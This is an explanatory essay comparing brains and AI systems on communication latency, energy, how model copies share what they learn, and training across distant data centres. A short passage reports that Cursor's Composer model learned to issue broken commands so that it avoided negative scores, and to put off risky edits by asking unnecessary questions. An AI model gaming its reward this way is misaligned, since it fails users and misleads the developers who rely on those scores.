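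Critics reply that the hemispheres can still exchange simple facts through the deeper pathways, or by cueing each other. For example, one hemisphere might move the eyes slightly towards the shape, and the other could notice the movement. Naming one of 16 positions takes only 4 bits, whereas comparing two detailed shapes takes far more. On this account, the results show how well two minds can coordinate over a narrow channel.

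Both sides of the debate over split-brain patients accept that the hemispheres can no longer combine detailed perceptions, but they disagree about whether that makes two minds. Measuring bandwidth can't settle this, because nobody has established how much information two halves must exchange to count as one mind. The patients show that a person can act in a unified way with only a small fraction of the normal communication between the hemispheres, as long as both halves share a body and see much the same surroundings.

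### Could a machine be the size of a planet?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that slow axons limit how large a brain can be and still work as a single unit. He assumes that axons carry signals at no more than 120 metres per second and that a signal must travel between any two parts and back in under 10 milliseconds. That leaves 5 milliseconds each way, which limits the brain to a sphere 60 centimetres across, with a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. A machine whose parts communicate at the speed of light could be as large as a dwarf planet. Light travels a third slower in glass fibre than in a vacuum, but a machine connected by fibre could still be 1,000 kilometres across.

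The contrast is larger for more ordinary axons. At 10 metres per second, which is still fast for a cortical axon, a spike takes 15 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres. In that time, light in fibre travels about 3,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from London to Cairo.

The arithmetic is right, but it allows both systems the same delay in milliseconds. A neuron that fires 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds between spikes, so it fires only once or twice during a 15-millisecond delay. A chip that runs at 2 billion cycles a second could go through 30 million cycles in that time. If it can't continue without the incoming result, all of those cycles are wasted.

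The delay therefore has to be compared with the *step time*, which is how long a system computes before its parts must exchange results. For a distance d, a signal speed v and a step time s, the ratio is:

R = latency / step time = d / (v × s)

If the parts do nothing while they wait, they are idle for R / (1 + R) of the time. That is 9 per cent of the time when R is 0.1, half when R is 1, and 99 per cent when R is 100. The step times for the machines below are round numbers chosen to show the range.

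| System | Latency | Step time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in one cortical column | 1 ms | 10 ms | 0.1 |
| Neurons 15 cm apart, at 10 m/s | 15 ms | 10 ms | 1.5 |
| Chips 2 m apart in a rack, exchanging every clock cycle | 10 ns | 0.5 ns | 20 |
| The same chips, exchanging every 50 microseconds | 10 ns | 50 µs | 0.0002 |
| Sites 1,000 km apart, exchanging every 50 microseconds | 5 ms | 50 µs | 100 |
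| The same sites, exchanging every 10 seconds | 5 ms | 10 s | 0.0005 |

A rack is too large for chips that need each other's results at every clock cycle. To keep the ratio of signal delay to cycle time at the brain's 1.5, a machine made of such chips could be only 15 centimetres across, the length of the brain's long fibres. The sizes match because light in fibre is 20 million times faster than the axon in this example, while the chip's cycle is 20 million times shorter than the neuron's 10 milliseconds. The match is exact only for the values chosen, and a slower neuron or a faster chip would shift it. Still, a machine that ran at full speed and was as tightly connected as a brain would be closer in size to a brain than to a planet.

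Bostrom's limit applies when something outside the system sets the deadline. A machine that has to answer a person within a tenth of a second can exchange signals with parts of itself a few thousand kilometres away, but a brain of that size could not do so in time. Wen and Chklovskii similarly argue that animals have limited time to react to their surroundings, so longer delays leave time for fewer steps of computation.

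Engineers can also choose how often the parts of a machine exchange results. Two sites 1,000 kilometres apart would be idle almost all the time if they split a model's layers between them and passed on results every 50 microseconds, but the delay would hardly matter if they computed separately for 10 seconds at a time. The formula leaves out message size. Sending a trillion-weight file takes two and a half seconds, which is 500 times the travel time between these sites, so bandwidth can become the limit once latency stops being one.

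Brains don't seem able to slow down much in this way. Jiang points out that mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume during evolution, while the frequencies of their electrical rhythms stayed much the same. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki and two colleagues think that a small number of thick, fast axons make up for the longer distances. Buzsáki has also suggested that muscles may determine this timing. The proteins that make them contract are similar across mammals, so commands have to arrive within similar times whatever the size of the brain. A brain that took ten times as long over each step could be larger, but it would probably control its body too slowly for the animal to survive.

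### Comparing the energy

The cortex also seems to use far more energy for communication than for computation. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimate that it uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, compared with the usual figure of 20 watts for the whole brain. The ratio depends on what counts as computation, and their narrow definition leaves out firing spikes and releasing transmitters, the chemicals that carry signals from one neuron to the next.

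Moving information takes a lot of energy in chips, as it does in brains. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, or roughly 64,000 times as much. The gap is smaller in practice because a chip can use a number many times after fetching it. Still, these figures suggest that much of the energy in a large system goes to moving information.

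NVIDIA estimates 40,000 Rubin chips for every 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power used by the rest of the site. Each chip therefore accounts for the same power as 125 brains. The 100-megawatt site uses the same power as 5 million brains, and a site with 400,000 chips would use the same power as 50 million.

It is much harder to say how much energy a particular task takes, because the brain uses nearly as much energy at rest as at work. In Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar describes her laboratory's review of brain scans, which found that demanding tasks raise the brain's consumption by only about 5 per cent. An hour of writing therefore takes about 1 watt-hour if we count only the extra energy, and about 20 if we count all the energy the brain uses. The brain accounts for about a fifth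 of a young adult's energy use, so counting the whole body raises the figure to about 100 watt-hours.

The energy an AI model uses per answer depends on how many users share the hardware. Suppose one copy runs on eight chips and draws 20 kilowatts. If it serves 200 people at once, each accounts for 100 watts, and an answer that takes a minute uses 1.7 watt-hours. With only 10 users, the same answer would use 33 watt-hours.

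The energy used in training is even harder to assign to individual answers. A 100-megawatt site that trained a model for 90 days would use 216,000 megawatt-hours. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, so the training run would use as much energy as about 60,000 brains do by that age. Unlike the energy that goes into a person's education, the training energy can be spread over billions of answers. It would add 216 watt-hours to each answer if the model gave a billion, but only about 2 if it gave 100 billion.

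## How do copies of a model pass on what they have learned?

When a surgeon dies, her skill is lost except for what she has taught or written down. A model's weights last as long as somebody keeps the file, and any suitable computer can run them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research on neural networks, thinks this difference could make digital computation a better form of intelligence than the brain. He has argued this in lectures since at least May 2023, when he gave one called "Two Paths to Intelligence" (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023).

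### Why nobody can copy a brain's knowledge

Digital circuits force every signal to be a clear 0 or 1, so a program runs the same way on every machine. Hinton writes in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but lets the same model run on physically different hardware.

A brain gives up that precision and saves energy. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton: Living with Alien Beings* (2026), a summary of his lecture at Queen's University in Canada, explains that a neuron multiplies by letting a voltage drive a current through a connection. The stronger the connection, the more charge flows. A digital chip needs roughly 16 × 16 = 256 single-bit operations to multiply two 16-bit numbers.

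The drawback of this saving is that learned settings cannot be copied accurately, because no two pieces of analogue hardware behave identically. Suppose a connection in one analogue chip passes 10 per cent more current than its setting indicates. If the task needs a strength of 0.55, training will set the connection to 0.50. In a second chip, where the same connection passes 10 per cent less current than indicated, a setting of 0.50 gives a strength of 0.45. Copying all the settings to the second chip would therefore produce the wrong strength at almost every connection. Brains differ from one another much more than this, since no neuron in one brain has an exact counterpart in another.

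Hinton calls this kind of computation *mortal* because the knowledge dies with the hardware. The only way to save it is to have a younger brain or machine imitate the older one, which he describes as "a slow and painful process".

He also thinks digital machines have a better way to learn. Backpropagation, the backward calculation that produces a gradient, needs an accurate record of what every layer did, which analogue hardware cannot easily supply. According to Hinton, backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for such hardware. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay by a researcher who spent years on biologically plausible substitutes for backpropagation, gives a similar account. Most of these substitutes optimise a slightly wrong target, which does little harm in small networks but makes the methods fail in large ones. Brains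 evidently learn well at a large scale, so there may be a better method that nobody has discovered.

### Averaging what the copies have learned

Hinton asked his audience at Queen's University to imagine a thousand students who each take a different course and keep sharing their weights. After a few years, every student would know all thousand courses. People cannot do this, but copies of a model do something close to it during training.

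Each copy starts with the same weights and reads different text. It calculates its own gradient from that text. The copies then exchange their gradients, and all of them apply the average:

w_new = w + η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here w stands for the current weights, g₁ to g_N for the gradients of the N copies, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton calling the procedure "very democratic".

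A model with only three weights shows how copies pass on what they have learned. Copy A reads about tax law, copy B reads about surgery, and the learning rate is 1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies before the step | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Change from copy A's text | +0.04 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Change from copy B's text | 0 | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| Average change | +0.02 | +0.03 | 0 |
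| Both copies after the step | 0.52 | −0.17 | 0.10 |

Copy A now has part of the change from B's text about surgery, though A has never read that text. Each change is applied at half strength, so the copies need further steps to learn it fully. The third weight has not changed, because the two texts pushed it in opposite directions.

If the two batches are the same size, the average equals the gradient that a single copy would have calculated from both together. The copies therefore learn the same amount from each passage as one copy would, but they get through the passages faster. If 1,000 copies share the reading and the exchanges take no time, they can finish a year of one copy's reading in under nine hours.

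In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton specifies copies of "exactly the same neural network". This condition is strict, because two networks can have the same structure and give the same answers, yet averaging their weights can produce a useless network. Suppose a tiny network with two internal units should give a positive number for an animal that miaows and a negative number for one that barks. In network A, the first unit responds to miaowing and the second to barking, and the output adds the first and subtracts the second. In network B, the units' roles are reversed, so the output subtracts the first and adds the second. Both networks classify every animal correctly. In their average, each unit responds at half strength to both miaowing and barking, and the output weights of +1 and −1 cancel to zero, so the network gives 0 for every animal.

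Copies that start from the same weights and combine their changes after every step cannot drift apart like this. If copies train separately for too long, their changes may no longer combine well, although engineers have found that copies can often go many steps between exchanges.

Some forms of training are sensitive to much smaller differences. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers often produce the attempts on one set of machines and update the weights on another. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that tiny numerical differences between the two sets of machines, too small to affect the quality of the answers, can make the training collapse. Training on attempts by an out-of-date version of the model causes similar trouble.

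### Teaching one model with another

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. Hinton, who helped develop the method, thinks brains can pass on knowledge only in a similar way. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) traces distillation to a paper he wrote with colleagues, and says that earlier researchers generally treated knowledge as inseparable from the medium that stored it.

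At each point in a text, the teacher gives a probability for every token that could come next. The student gives its own probabilities, and the training program measures the mismatch:

L = −Σ p_teacher(k) × log₂ p_student(k)

The sum runs over all possible tokens k, and L is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce L, then moves on to the next token.

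Hinton illustrates what the student gains with a picture of a BMW. The teacher might give "garbage truck" a probability of one in ten thousand and "carrot" one in ten million. From this, the student learns that a BMW looks much more like a garbage truck than a carrot. A label that gave only the correct answer would not contain this information.

With 32,000 possible tokens, the number in Hinton's lecture, the correct token alone carries at most 15 bits of information. The full list of probabilities, at 16 bits each, takes up 512,000 bits. Most of the probabilities are close to zero and easy to predict, so the list contains much less useful information than that, but it can still contain far more than the correct token alone.

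Human teachers can't give their students such a list of probabilities. A surgeon can show a trainee the movement she makes, but not the probabilities of the thousands of movements she might have made instead. Hinton estimates that speech carries about 6 bits per word, which agrees with the estimate of 1 bit per character for English. A developer who has only the written answers of another company's model has a similar disadvantage, because the answers show which tokens the model chose but not the probabilities of the rest.

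Distillation is slower than copying a file because the student model has to be trained. It is also less exact, because the student matches the teacher on the examples it was trained on but may behave differently on others, as human pupils do.

### How much information is in a trillion weights?

A trillion weights at 16 bits each come to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A link of 1 terabit per second can send them in 16 seconds, while a person communicating at 10 bits per second would need about 50,000 years.

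Hinton himself makes such comparisons, though his ratios vary. In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he compares about 100 bits for a sentence with "trillions of bits" when copies average their gradients. In a lecture in Hobart, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton: AI and Our Future* (2026), he assumed an exchange of a billion bits, which gives a factor of ten million. The ratio is "millions of times" in the Bristol abstract and "billions of times" in the Queen's lecture.

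All these comparisons count only the useful information in human speech, but they count every bit in the machines' messages. A fair comparison needs an estimate of how much useful information a weight holds.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training small language models on random sequences of tokens. Random data contain no grammar or facts to help with prediction, so a model can only do better than chance by memorising. The researchers also know exactly how much information the data contain. For example, if each token is a random choice among 1,024, a sequence of 64 tokens contains 640 bits. If a trained model predicts the tokens so well that 100 bits are enough to specify the sequence, it must have stored the other 540.

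Morris and colleagues then gave each model more and more data until the amount of information it stored about the data levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so nearly all the extra bits held no information about the data.

Other experiments give different values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used invented facts instead of random sequences and found about 2 bits per weight. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small models trained on random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per weight. The largest model in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities has 6.86 million weights, so applying their result to a trillion weights means extrapolating by a factor of more than 100,000. If the result holds at that size, a trillion weights can store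 at most 3.6 trillion bits of memorised data, and the 50,000 years fall to about 11,000. At 0.8 bits per weight, they fall to 2,500.

Even careful work can confuse the size of a model's file with the amount of information it holds. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about a trillion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, and calculates that it has about 3 bits of capacity per token. This implies about 30 bits per weight, close to the size of a weight stored at 32-bit precision. Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per weight would give about 0.36 bits per token. A model with so little capacity has to find general patterns, and in Morris and colleagues' tests on real text, models shifted from memorising to generalising at about the point where the data exceeded their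 capacity.

### What a gradient can contain

Copies in training exchange gradients rather than finished knowledge, and there is a much lower limit on how much information a gradient can give them. The training program calculates each gradient from the current weights and a batch of text. All the copies already have the weights, so the gradient gives them no information that they could not get from the text.

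Suppose a copy has read 10 million tokens. At about 5 bits of useful information per token, the text contains 50 million bits. For a trillion-weight model, the gradient computed from that text takes up 16 trillion bits, over 300,000 times as much, but contains no more information than the text.

Sending the text instead of gradients would need far less bandwidth, but every copy would have to read it and repeat the calculation, so dividing up the reading would be pointless. Exchanging gradients mainly saves computation. A person who receives 10 million tokens as a shelf of books faces the same problem, because nobody else can learn the material for her. The books arrive in a day, but reading them takes about 540 hours at 230 words a minute.

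Reinforcement learning gives a model less information than learning to predict text does. In text prediction, every token provides some feedback, whereas an attempt at a maths problem may run to thousands of tokens and only be marked right or wrong at the end. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that a model absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token from reinforcement learning.

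The company, which develops AI models and training tools, tested what follows from this with a method called LoRA. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction, or adapter, for each table of weights W:

W′ = W + γBA

B and A are much smaller tables, and γ is a constant. In the smallest version, B is a single column and A is a single row, so the correction to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

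Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. The smallest adapter, with about 3 million numbers, reached the same accuracy as training all 8 billion of the model's weights, within the noise of the experiment. The company's explanation is that 320,000 attempts at one bit each supply only 320,000 bits, which the adapter can easily hold. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, had 5.3 million attempts in training, and the company predicts that a small adapter could match that result too.

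One bit per attempt is an upper limit. If a model succeeds half the time, a verdict carries a full bit, but if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is 0.08 bits. The experiment shows that a small adapter has enough capacity, but it doesn't measure how much the training used. At 3.6 bits per weight, 3 million weights could hold over 30 times the 320,000 bits.

The time a message would take at a person's 10 bits per second therefore depends on what one counts:

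| What the message contains | Bits | Time at 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at 16 bits each | 16 trillion | 50,000 years |
| The same weights at the capacity Morris and colleagues measured | 3.6 trillion | 11,000 years |
| The same weights at 0.8 bits each | 0.8 trillion | 2,500 years |
| Useful information in 10 million tokens of text | 50 million | 58 days |
| Verdicts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | up to 5.3 million | 6 days |
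| Verdicts in Thinking Machines Lab's maths experiment | up to 320,000 | 9 hours |

The last two rows show that the size of a file is a misleading measure of how much a model has just learned. They do not mean that somebody could teach a person the same skills in that time, because the verdicts are only useful together with the attempts they refer to, and a model has to turn them into changes to its weights.

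### A few well-aimed bits

Reinforcement learning can bring large improvements in as few as ten training steps, even though it provides very little information per attempt. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* tries to explain why. Predicting text provides far more information, but most of it concerns which word comes next and has little to do with whether an answer is right. In reinforcement learning, each attempt is graded with a single bit, which concerns exactly what the developer wants to improve.

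The essay's main evidence is a comparison with training a model to predict every token in its own successful answers. This training supplies far more bits than the verdicts do, but it improves the model less. The essay is speculative by its own description and contains no original measurements.

If this is right, a few bits of information are enough only when the model can already almost do the task. They can't teach it a language from scratch. Older game-playing programs had to learn everything from the score, and they needed far more practice at simple Atari games than a person, who can pick one up in minutes because they already know how to see and act and need only a small adjustment. Similarly, the surgeon can tell her team "same as yesterday" because they already know what to do.

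People are also good at remembering what they learn from a single example. In Hobart, Hinton used the invented sentence "She scrummed him with the frying pan". Most listeners guess at once that "scrummed" means something like "hit", and they may remember the word the next day. A language model can make the same guess, but its weights don't change without further training.

Training usually takes many repetitions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. People forget most lists of facts too, but they rarely need 100 exposures to remember a fact that matters to them.

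In an interview that Digital Scholarship reposted, Hinton says the largest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knows far more. He takes this as a sign that chatbots have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

However, a chatbot has also read far more. Ten trillion tokens at 5 bits each contain 50 trillion bits. Zheng and Meister's estimate for a human lifetime is less than 4 gigabytes, or 32 billion bits, which is about 1,500 times less, though it leaves out whatever people learn without noticing. Hinton says that chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person. If so, they would learn a similar amount from each bit, because they also take in thousands of times more. His argument for sharing still holds, because no person could read 10 trillion tokens and many copies can divide them up. But the claim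 that machines have a better learning method needs other evidence.

### What deployed models learn from their users

In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown quotes Hinton as saying in 2023 that "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it". This is true of copies that exchange gradients during training, but the weights of copies answering users normally stay frozen, so what a user explains to one copy does not reach the others.

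Developers usually use written memory to carry information from one conversation to another. The software saves a note from the conversation and adds it to the model's input when it seems relevant again. If the developer allows it, other copies can read the same note within seconds. But the model doesn't retain the note, so it has to read it each time, and the note can hold only what can be put into words. Written memory is therefore subject to part of the limit on human communication that Hinton argues machines escape, although a model reads much faster than a person.

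Adapters are another option. Thinking Machines Lab's smallest adapter contains 3 million numbers, which take up 6 megabytes at 16 bits each. One server can hold many adapters and use them side by side with the same base model, so a company could have its own version of a model at little extra cost. An adapter this small suits a narrow range of skills, because learning slows once the training data exceed what it can hold. Versions with different adapters are no longer identical, so what one customer's version learns does not automatically reach the others.

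A lesson reaches the weights of every copy only when the developer retrains the model and sends out the new file. Cursor, which makes programming tools, does this for its model Composer and calls the method real-time reinforcement learning. It announced the method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. The software records how programmers react to the model during their ordinary work. Cursor converts billions of tokens from these interactions into scores, trains the model on them and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

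The measured gains were modest. According to daily.dev, programmers kept the model's edits 2.28 per cent more often, and follow-up messages that showed dissatisfaction fell by 3.13 per cent. These are the company's own figures and cover only one product.

Cursor's system is closer to Hinton's picture than a chatbot with fixed weights is, because one conversation can change the weights of every copy. It is much slower than his remark suggests, but file transfer accounts for little of the delay. Machine Learning at Scale (2026) describes how Cursor trained a later version, Composer 2, with 1.04 trillion weights, and sent the updates to a separate company's servers through ordinary cloud storage. Sending all the weights at 16 bits each would take less than three minutes at 100 gigabits per second, so most of a five-hour cycle must go on collecting reactions, training and checking the result.

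A model may gain useful information surprisingly slowly, even when it learns from many people at once. If a five-hour cycle contained a million interactions, each with a score worth one bit, the model would receive about 56 bits per second. That is only a little faster than the 39 bits per second that Coupé and colleagues calculated for one person's speech.

Users' reactions are also an imperfect guide to what they want. Composer learned to issue broken commands because it could avoid a negative score when a command failed. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. A human apprentice might try the same tricks, but a supervisor who noticed could explain the problem in a sentence, while Cursor's engineers first had to find the fault in the scoring.

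Retraining on recent use also makes rare lessons hard to learn, because averaging weakens them. In the example with three weights, averaging two copies left each lesson at half strength. In a batch of a million interactions, one programmer's correction makes up a millionth of the average, and it has a lasting effect only if many others push the weights in the same direction. A surgeon, by contrast, may recognise an unusual complication for the rest of her career after meeting it once. Averaging does, however, protect the model from one user's mistakes.

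## What does it take to train one model in lockstep across distant sites?

Copies of a model train in *lockstep* when they average their gradients after every step, because none can start the next step until it has the average. The exchange is quickest when all the chips are in one building. According to Li, Golden and colleagues' *ScaleAcross Explorer* (2026), Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building, but used more than 100,000 chips in several buildings for Llama 4. Microsoft has since connected its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta.

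### Running out of power in one place

Developers spread training across sites mainly because they cannot get enough electricity at one site. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for building the Atlanta site so far from the Wisconsin one. Cooling adds to the problem. A rack at these sites draws about 140 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, so Microsoft has to pump liquid through the racks to remove it.

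Epoch AI's 2025 design study *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* projects training clusters of 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continue. No power plant in the United States is that large, and applications to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid already take over 55 months to process.

Smaller amounts of power are easier to find. Utilities build for the hours of highest demand, so many plants stand idle for most of the year. Epoch AI found a gas plant in Maryland that has about 800 megawatts to spare and produces only 2 per cent of what it could in a year. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if they cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. But this capacity is scattered, so a developer who wants to use it to train one model has to connect many sites.

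### Three ways to divide the work

Engineers can split the work of training *within a layer*, so that each chip holds some of the weights of every layer. They can split it *by layer*, with the first half of the layers at one site and the second half at another. Or they can split it *by data*, so that each site has a complete copy of the model and trains it on different text. Large training runs usually combine these methods.

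Chips that share a layer have to combine their results before the next layer can start. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and the chips exchange results four times per layer for each piece of text, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. With 1,000 kilometres of fibre between the chips, each exchange takes at least 5 milliseconds, so the 400 exchanges would add at least two seconds. In a rack, where a signal arrives after about 10 nanoseconds, they would add about 4 microseconds.

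Splitting the model by layer requires fewer exchanges between sites. The first site passes its results to the second, which finishes the calculation and sends back what the first site needs to compute its part of the gradient. To keep both sites busy, engineers cut each batch into small pieces and send them through one after another. Each piece requires a transfer in each direction, and a late transfer can delay the pieces behind it.

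When sites split the training data between them, they only have to combine their gradients once per step. The backward calculation begins with the last layer, so a site can send that layer's gradient while it is still working on the earlier ones. This overlap keeps much of the travel time from lengthening the step.

Meta uses all three methods at different distances. It splits the work within a layer only among chips in the same zone of a building, divides the layers between zones, and divides the data between buildings. Only 11.3 per cent of the traffic passes between buildings, and 99 per cent of the messages sent that way arrive within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building.

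Splitting by data can be the worse choice for very large models, because each site must send a gradient with one entry for every weight, however little text it has read. If the sites split the work by layer instead, they send a list of intermediate results for every token. With 16,000 numbers of 16 bits each in that list, a batch of 60 million tokens produces about 15 terabits of traffic in each direction. The gradient of a 100-billion-weight model is 1.6 terabits, so splitting by data sends far less. For a trillion-weight model, the gradient is 16 terabits and that advantage disappears.

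This matters most for *mixture-of-experts* models, which have very many weights but use only some of them for each token. Li and colleagues compared splitting by data with splitting by layer over links with a sixteenth of the capacity the chips could have filled. Splitting by data was 28 per cent faster for an ordinary model with 17 billion weights, but splitting by layer was 49 per cent faster for a model with 128 groups of specialised weights, or experts. These tests used only 64 and 128 chips. When the researchers simulated an ordinary model on 100,000 chips, splitting by layer was at most 6.6 per cent slower, so the choice may matter less in a large run.

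### Adding up gradients in a ring

When sites split the training data, each site needs the sum of all their gradients. If one of 23 sites collected the gradients, it would have to receive 22 full gradients at every step. A ring avoids this because each site sends gradient data only to its neighbours.

Suppose three sites train a model with three weights, and each site has one number per weight. In round 1, site 1 sends its first number to site 2, site 2 sends its second to site 3, and site 3 sends its third to site 1. Each site adds the number it receives to its own number for the same weight. In round 2, each site passes on the sum it has just calculated, and the next site adds its own number for that weight.

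| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own gradients | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| After round 1 | 1, 2, 12 | 5, 5, 6 | 7, 13, 9 |
| After round 2 | 1, 15, 12 | 5, 5, 18 | 12, 13, 9 |
| After rounds 3 and 4 | 12, 15, 18 | 12, 15, 18 | 12, 15, 18 |

After two rounds, site 3 has the total for the first weight, site 1 for the second and site 2 for the third. The sites pass these totals around the ring in two more rounds, then divide each by three to get the average.

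Each site has sent four numbers, a third more than its own gradient contains. In a ring of M sites, each site sends 2 × (M − 1) / M times the size of its gradient, which is less than twice that size however many sites join. Epoch AI assumes that data travel around the ring in both directions at once, so each direction carries just under one gradient's worth of data. More sites also mean more switches, but each switch adds a delay of only about 28 microseconds.

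Each site runs many copies of the model and adds up their gradients before sending anything to the other sites. NVIDIA describes this process in three steps. First, the chips at each site sum their gradients, and each chip keeps a different part of the total. Each chip then combines its part with the matching parts from the other sites. Finally, the chips at each site share the combined parts with one another. If a site runs 100 copies, it sends one gradient instead of 100.

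### Ten gigawatts across 23 sites

Epoch AI used the ring in its design for a 10-gigawatt training run. The design places data centres next to 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites would hold about 3.7 million NVIDIA chips. In 100 days, these could train a model with 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens, using about 100 times as much computation as training Grok 4, the largest run at the time.

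The model would read 1.1 billion tokens per step. It would therefore need about 1.8 million steps, and each could last 4.8 seconds. The time for the exchange after each step is:

T = bits / bandwidth + latency

At 16 bits per weight, the gradient takes up about 1.15 petabits. Epoch AI assumes links of 6 petabits per second in each direction. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre:

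T = 1.15 Pb / (6 Pb/s) + 24 ms = 192 ms + 24 ms = 216 ms

Epoch AI rounds this to 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips did nothing during the exchange, training would take only 4.5 per cent longer, or 104.5 days instead of 100.

Sending the data takes eight times as long as the signal's journey, so bandwidth matters much more than distance:

| Network | Sending | Latency | Total compared with a 4.8-second step |
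|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's design | 192 ms | 24 ms | 4.5% |
| A ring twice as long | 192 ms | 48 ms | 5% |
| Half the bandwidth | 384 ms | 24 ms | 8.5% |
| 200 Tb/s, the capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable | 5.8 s | 24 ms | 1.2 times as long |
| 10 Gb/s, a company's internet connection | 32 hours | 100 ms | 24,000 times as long |

Over the 10-gigabit line, the 1.8 million exchanges would take about 6,600 years. Epoch AI calculates that in one second such a line could exchange the gradient of a model with at most 560 million weights, and its hypothetical model is about 130,000 times larger.

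Each 6-petabit link would need about 120 pairs of fibres. That is a lot of capacity, but less than Meta reports for the links between its regions.

The fibre would cost about $290 million, mostly for digging, because burying a cable costs about $53,000 per kilometre and the cable itself about $6,700. Switches would add $120 million, bringing the total to about $410 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the racks of chips would cost another $150 billion.

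### What if the batches are smaller?

The result depends most on the batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond the *critical batch size*, enlarging it further brings little benefit. Research by Bergsma and colleagues suggests that this critical size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. Epoch AI extrapolated their results to 2,000 trillion tokens, whereas Meta trained its largest Llama 4 model on just over 30 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens, and Li and colleagues put the critical size for recent models in the tens of millions.

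With batches of 63 million tokens, Epoch AI's training run would need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each. Exchanges between sites would add 79 days to the 100 days of computation. Ten times as much bandwidth would reduce the delay to 16 days, but latency would keep it from falling below 9 days with any amount of bandwidth. A company could avoid much of this delay by letting sites work alone for many steps between exchanges, but that would no longer be lockstep training.

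Step length also helps explain why experts disagree about how much distance matters. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) thought that a 43-millisecond round trip between the American coasts would be hard to overcome in ordinary lockstep training. That delay is 16 per cent of a 0.27-second step but less than 1 per cent of a 4.8-second one.

Epoch AI's estimate is pessimistic in assuming that the chips cannot compute while they exchange gradients, but it may be too optimistic about lost data. Networks divide data into small units called packets and resend any that get lost. Epoch AI expects the network to resend about one packet per exchange, which adds about a millisecond.

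Li and colleagues report that Meta loses packets more than 20 times as often between regions as inside a building. They simulated raising a link's latency from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond, the delay over about 200 kilometres of fibre, which is close to the average distance between neighbours in Epoch AI's ring. Each training step took 7 per cent longer without packet loss and 30 per cent longer when the network lost one packet in 5,000. The simulated model and network differ from Epoch AI's, so these percentages may not apply to its design, but they suggest that reliability could matter more than distance.

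Epoch AI also concedes that these particular power plants are unlikely to have so much capacity ready for data centres. But it deliberately chose a difficult case. Developers would probably use a 10-gigawatt cluster much of the time for reinforcement learning and producing training text, which are easier to divide between sites.

### What companies have done so far

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, describes training the largest one in lockstep on chips in several data centres. Google split the model across the chips in each closely connected group and split the data between groups. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar approach for a later model, with 8,960 chips in each group.

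Neither report gives the distances. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 2.5 needed between 2 and 20 of these groups and suspects they were in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio.

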